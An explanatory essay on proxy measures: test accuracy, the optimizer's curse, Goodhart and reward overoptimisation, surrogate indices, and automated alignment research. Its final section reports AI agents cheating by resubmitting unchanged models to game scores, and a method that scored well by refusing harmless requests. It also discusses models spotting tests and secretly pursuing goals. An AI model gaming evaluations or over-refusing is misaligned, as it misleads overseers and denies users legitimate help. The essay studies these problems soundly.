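The test passes 135 hypotheses, 40 true and 95 false, so about 30% of them are true. Putting these through a second test that is just as accurate and makes unrelated mistakes leaves 32 true hypotheses and nine or ten false ones, which raises the true share to about 77%.

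The calculation is quicker with odds. The starting odds are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19, and each pass has a Bayes factor of 8 (0.8 ÷ 0.1):

odds after both tests = (1 ÷ 19) × 8 × 8 = 64 ÷ 19

The second Bayes factor of 8 is correct only if the two tests' mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely if both tests use the same cell line. If half of the 95 false hypotheses pass the second test for the same reason they passed the first, 32 true and about 48 false ones remain, so only 40% of the survivors are true. The second pass then has a Bayes factor of 1.6 (0.8 ÷ 0.5), even though the test might still pass only 10% of false hypotheses that the first test hadn't screened.

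A laboratory can measure this overlap by running both tests on hypotheses it knows to be false. If it tests 200, about 20 should pass the first test. If two of those 20 also pass the second, the tests' mistakes look unrelated. If ten do, the laboratory should use 1.6. If it can't run this check, it can see whether its decision would be the same at 40% and 77%.

### Why the top-scoring hypothesis disappoints

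Many proxies give a score instead of a pass or fail. Suppose an AI judge scores all 1,000 hypotheses, and its scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the hypotheses' eventual value. If both follow a bell curve, the highest score will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, but the expected value of that hypothesis is much lower:

expected value = correlation × score = 0.3 × 3.2 ≈ 1 standard deviation above average

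The hypothesis that scores highest out of 1,000 is a good choice, with about an 85% chance of being better than the average hypothesis. But its score usually overstates how good it is, because coming first tends to take a lot of luck as well as some merit.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even when every estimate is right on average. In their example, reproduced in the forum article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. Their remedy is hierarchical Bayesian analysis (noted in a 2026 blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*), which pulls each estimate towards the average for its group, and pulls noisy estimates further.

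Multiplying a hypothesis's score by the correlation between scores and value gives its expected value, which can change the ranking. If the AI judge's scores correlate with value at 0.3, a hypothesis it scores at 3 has an expected value of 0.9. A hypothesis that scores only 2 with an expert panel has an expected value of 1.2 if the panel's scores correlate with value at 0.6.

Generating more hypotheses helps little. With a million instead of 1,000, the top-scoring hypothesis would score about 4.9, but its expected true value would be about 1.5. A judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.6 with true value could pick one worth about 1.9 on average from the original 1,000. If the laboratory could measure the true value of the original judge's top ten from those 1,000, the best of them would be worth about 2.3 on average.

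These figures depend on very large errors being rare. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how picking the highest scores can become useless or even harmful when extreme errors are more common than extreme values. Suppose a fault in the data gives one hypothesis in 500 a score ten standard deviations too high. The correlation would fall only from 0.30 to 0.27, so a routine check might miss the problem. But the top-scoring hypothesis out of 1,000 would have one of these inflated scores 86% of the time.

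### Training the system on the score

Picking the best of 1,000 hypotheses doesn't change the AI system. If a developer also trains the system to score well, it will write different hypotheses, and a proxy that worked on the old ones may not work on the new ones. In the running example, suppose training raises the share of false hypotheses that pass the first test from 10% to 40%, while true ones stay as common and pass as often. The number of hypotheses that pass rises from 135 to 420, which looks like progress, but the share of those that are true falls from 30% to under 10%.

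According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high scores go with real quality early in training, but the link breaks down as the system moves into unfamiliar territory, where superficial features dominate the score. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this decline in 2023. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that in their study the proxy score kept rising while performance on the ground truth peaked and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls this fall overoptimisation. The "ground truth" was itself a reward model standing in for people, so the result doesn't show how soon performance peaks in practice.

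Heavy selection can do the same damage without any training. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a small invented problem in which a model picks from a few possible outputs. The average true reward began at 0.31. As the number of attempts grew, choosing the highest-scoring one raised the average to about 0.68, then lowered it towards 0.10 as one overrated output came to win nearly every time. Training had a similar effect, raising the average to about 0.67 before it fell to 0.40. With a different proxy score, which most overrated an output that was already common, both methods lowered the true reward from the start.

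*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) points out that AI lets people make more attempts with the same resources and report only the best. A developer who trains on one proxy should therefore keep another out of both training and selection, and stop training when the score on the second no longer improves. The laboratory should also remeasure the accuracy of its tests after each round of training, because the old Bayes factors apply to the system as it was before that round.

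### Predicting a long-term outcome from short-term ones

Economists also have to wait years for results. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several short-term results into one prediction of a long-term outcome. The method needs an experiment that measured the short-term results and a separate set of older records that contains both those results and the long-term outcome.

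surrogate index = average long-term outcome of people in the older records with the same short-term results and background

predicted long-term effect = average index in the treated group − average index in the comparison group

Suppose that among past patients with liver scarring, the five-year risk of liver failure was 2 percentage points lower for every 10% fall in liver stiffness, and another point lower for every 10% fall in a blood marker. If a new drug reduces stiffness by 20% and the marker by 10%, the predicted risk falls by (2 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 5 percentage points.

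The prediction is right only under three assumptions:

- **Fair comparison:** The treated and comparison groups were alike at the start, apart from differences the analysis adjusts for. Random assignment takes care of this.
- **Surrogacy:** The treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term results that researchers measured. This is the key assumption, which the statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989.
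- **Comparability:** The short-term results predict the outcome in the same way in the older records as in the new experiment.

Medicine has a well-known case in which a short-term measure failed as a substitute for the long-term outcome. Heart-attack survivors with many irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs reduced the irregular beats but also harmed the heart in a way that counting those beats did not detect.

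Hidden differences between people can also mislead. Healthier patients may have both better blood results and longer lives, even if improving the blood results doesn't extend life. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), this can make the index overestimate long-term benefits. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a version of the index that allows for these differences.

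Athey and colleagues tested their method on a job-training programme in Riverside, California, where a randomised trial had followed people for nine years. They hid the long-term results and predicted them using records from three other places. The programme had actually raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points.

| Quarters of data used | Assuming the effect so far will last | Surrogate index |
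|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the actual long-term effect, while the simple assumption gave an estimate nearly twice as high as the actual effect. The index did worse with only one quarter. A check found that comparability didn't hold, because people in Riverside went on to work slightly less than people elsewhere with the same short-term results. The error was small this time, but without assuming surrogacy, the six-quarter data were compatible with any effect on employment from an 18.6-point fall to a 12.4-point rise. Nobody could have known in advance that six quarters would be enough, so Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several studies.

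*Estimating long-term treatment effects* compared the index with the results of nine long-running randomised trials in development economics. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average, and its standard errors were about half as large as those from the real outcomes. Because the estimates were biased, the smaller standard errors can make people too confident in them. The bias was no smaller where the index predicted outcomes well in the older records, so a good fit to past data doesn't show that the method will work for a new treatment.

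Online companies have far more practice than drug developers, since some run over 10,000 experiments a year. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of 26 experts, who largely agreed that an effect rarely changes direction between the short and long term, and that the short-term version of the target measure is often hard to beat as a predictor of the long-term result. In one exception, Facebook weakened its filters against clickbait and similar content for some users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. The experts also warned about gaming. For example, a company might find that activity after seven days predicts activity after 60, then send everyone a notification on day seven, which raises activity that day without affecting activity at day 60.

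The biggest weakness of using past records to judge AI hypotheses is probably that an AI scientist's most original proposals are the least like anything in those records. Records of older drugs, for example, are most useful for judging a new drug that works in a similar way.

### Choosing the next test

In the running example, suppose an experiment that settles whether a hypothesis is true costs $100,000, and the second quick test costs $1,000 per hypothesis. The laboratory can afford ten experiments.

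| Hypotheses that go forward | Share true | True ones among ten | Cost per true one if all are tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 that pass one test | 30% | 3 | $338,000 |
| About 42 that pass two unrelated tests | 77% | 7 or 8 | $134,000 |
| About 80 that pass two tests with shared mistakes | 40% | 4 | $254,000 |

The second test is worth paying for even if it shares half of the first test's mistakes. On these figures, it lowers the cost per true hypothesis if it costs less than about half as much as the experiment, or less than about a fifth as much if the tests share those mistakes. But it rejects eight true hypotheses. That hardly matters to a laboratory with more candidates than it can test, but it would matter if one of the eight were the only promising treatment for a disease.

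A test is worth running only if some result would change what the laboratory does. Suppose a hypothesis has passed two unrelated tests and now has a 77% chance of being true. Failing a third would lower that only to 43%. A laboratory that runs the experiment for any hypothesis above 30% would go ahead either way, so it should skip the third test.

Quick tests can also be better than slow ones overall. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) studied 200 experiments at Netflix and concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, the benefit of running more tests with short-term measures outweighed the greater reliability of long-term results. But the short-term measure has to predict the long-term result well. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), targeting customers by their first few months of revenue did not detectably improve on a company's existing policy,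 while predictions from a surrogate index closely matched revenue over 18 months. Sigerson and colleagues insist that some long experiments are still necessary, because nobody can validate a short-term measure without them.

The laboratory also has to weigh likely small gains against unlikely large ones. Suppose hypothesis A has a 40% chance of helping 1,000 patients, and hypothesis B has a 2% chance of helping 50,000. On average, A would help 400 patients and B would help 1,000, so B looks better. But B's advantage depends on a small probability that is hard to estimate. If the true figure is 0.5%, B would help only 250 patients on average. When ambitious hypotheses are chosen from a long list, their chances are especially likely to be overestimated, because picking the highest estimates favors those that are too high.

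Even if the 2% estimate is right, a laboratory that spends all ten experiments on hypotheses like B has an 82% chance of finding nothing. A funder with hundreds of projects can accept those odds more easily than a small laboratory. Either could first run a cheap test that B would probably fail if it were false, and pay for the remaining work only if B passes.

### How much evidence is enough

The probability needed depends on what happens if the hypothesis turns out to be false:

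act if probability > loss if false ÷ (loss if false + gain if true)

| Action | Gain if true | Loss if false | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a cell experiment | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| Run a small trial of an approved drug | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Give the drug to every patient | 1 | 9 | 90% |

These gains and losses are again illustrative, and only the ratio within each row matters. An untested hypothesis from the list of 1,000 has a 5% chance of being true, which is borderline for a cell experiment. One that has passed a single test has a 30% chance, which is enough to justify a small trial. Even a 77% chance, though more than enough for that trial, is too low to justify treating everyone.

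The rule assumes that doing nothing causes no harm. If patients are dying and have no other treatment, as with COVID-19 in early 2020, waiting is harmful too, and the threshold for acting should be lower. Doctors can often limit the harm an unproven drug might do by giving it only within a trial, so that they find out quickly if it hurts patients. Acting should require much stronger evidence when nobody could notice or undo a mistake.

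### AI systems that do alignment research

Alignment researchers face the same decision about methods for making AI systems safer. They can measure within hours whether a method makes today's model less deceptive. Finding out whether it will still work on a more capable future model takes much longer, and a wrong answer could be very harmful.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten problems that have quick tests, including deception, sycophancy and susceptibility to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). For each problem, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each one on a small open model for about half an hour, and saw its scores on several benchmarks. The evaluation rejected methods that damaged the model's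 general abilities.

The best methods closed from 26% (for sycophancy) to 96% (for exploiting flawed rewards) of the gap to a perfect score. They also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven problems for which those researchers had proposed any. The comparison was unequal because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that each winning score is the best of roughly 150 and therefore too high, as Smith and Winkler would predict. In 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, agents resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance.

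The argument that quick tests are enough depends on how well their results carried over to other tests and models. For all ten problems, the leading methods improved on the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost always did better in open-ended audits, in which another AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released, but the measure was the audit Sonnet 5 had been optimising for.

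If each model is only a little more capable than the last, researchers can check their methods at every step. New models arrive every few months, so feedback comes far sooner than in medicine. AI agents are also becoming useful on less routine problems. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on weak-to-strong supervision. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 97% of the gap between learning from a weaker model and learning from correct answers, for about $18,000. Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) that such agents could do a huge amount of work to improve how people evaluate harder research.

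The first argument on the other side is that a good score can easily mislead. When agents in Chen and colleagues' study optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), their best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On three other benchmarks for the same problem, it closed 69%, 2% and −12%. Optimising several benchmarks at once worked better, but the benefit seemed to level off. On a ten-point audit of prompt injection, the middle-ranked method did 5.3 points better than the worst-ranked one, and the best-ranked method did only 0.4 points better than the middle one. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two problems, so they couldn't tell whether the gains had really stopped. In a longer run on a larger model, the submission with the highest safety score achieved it partly by refusing too many harmless requests.

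The comparability assumption is also harder to justify for a more capable model, which may recognise a test that today's models don't, or fail only during work that lasts for days. Chen and colleagues list rare and unknown failures among the problems their approach can't yet handle, because no benchmark exists for agents to improve on. They didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They propose research into which quick measures predict slow outcomes, the question a surrogate index is designed to answer.

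Bowkis and colleagues add that nobody can safely test a very capable system by giving it a real chance to do serious harm, so there may never be a final outcome to check the proxies against. They imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals, but that all rely on the same theory of how such models behave. As an illustration, suppose each paper would be favourable 90% of the time if the model were safe and 30% of the time if it weren't. Ten independent favourable papers would multiply the odds that the model is safe by about 59,000. But if there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and all ten papers would then be favourable whatever the model was like, they multiply the odds by only 2.4.

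If the model initially has a 90% probability of being safe, those ten papers would raise it to about 96%. That may be enough to release a chatbot whose faults users will report and developers can fix. But if a mistake would do 999 times as much harm as a success would do good, the rule above requires a probability of 99.9%, and more papers based on the same theory would hardly help.

Quick tests therefore seem good enough for choosing methods for current models, but too weak to justify trusting a much more capable model with power that people couldn't take back. Developers could gather stronger evidence by recording, before they train each new model, how well they expect every method to work on it, but a convincing record would take years to build. If the forecasts proved right for eight models in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, and a ninth model far more capable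 than the others might not follow the same pattern.
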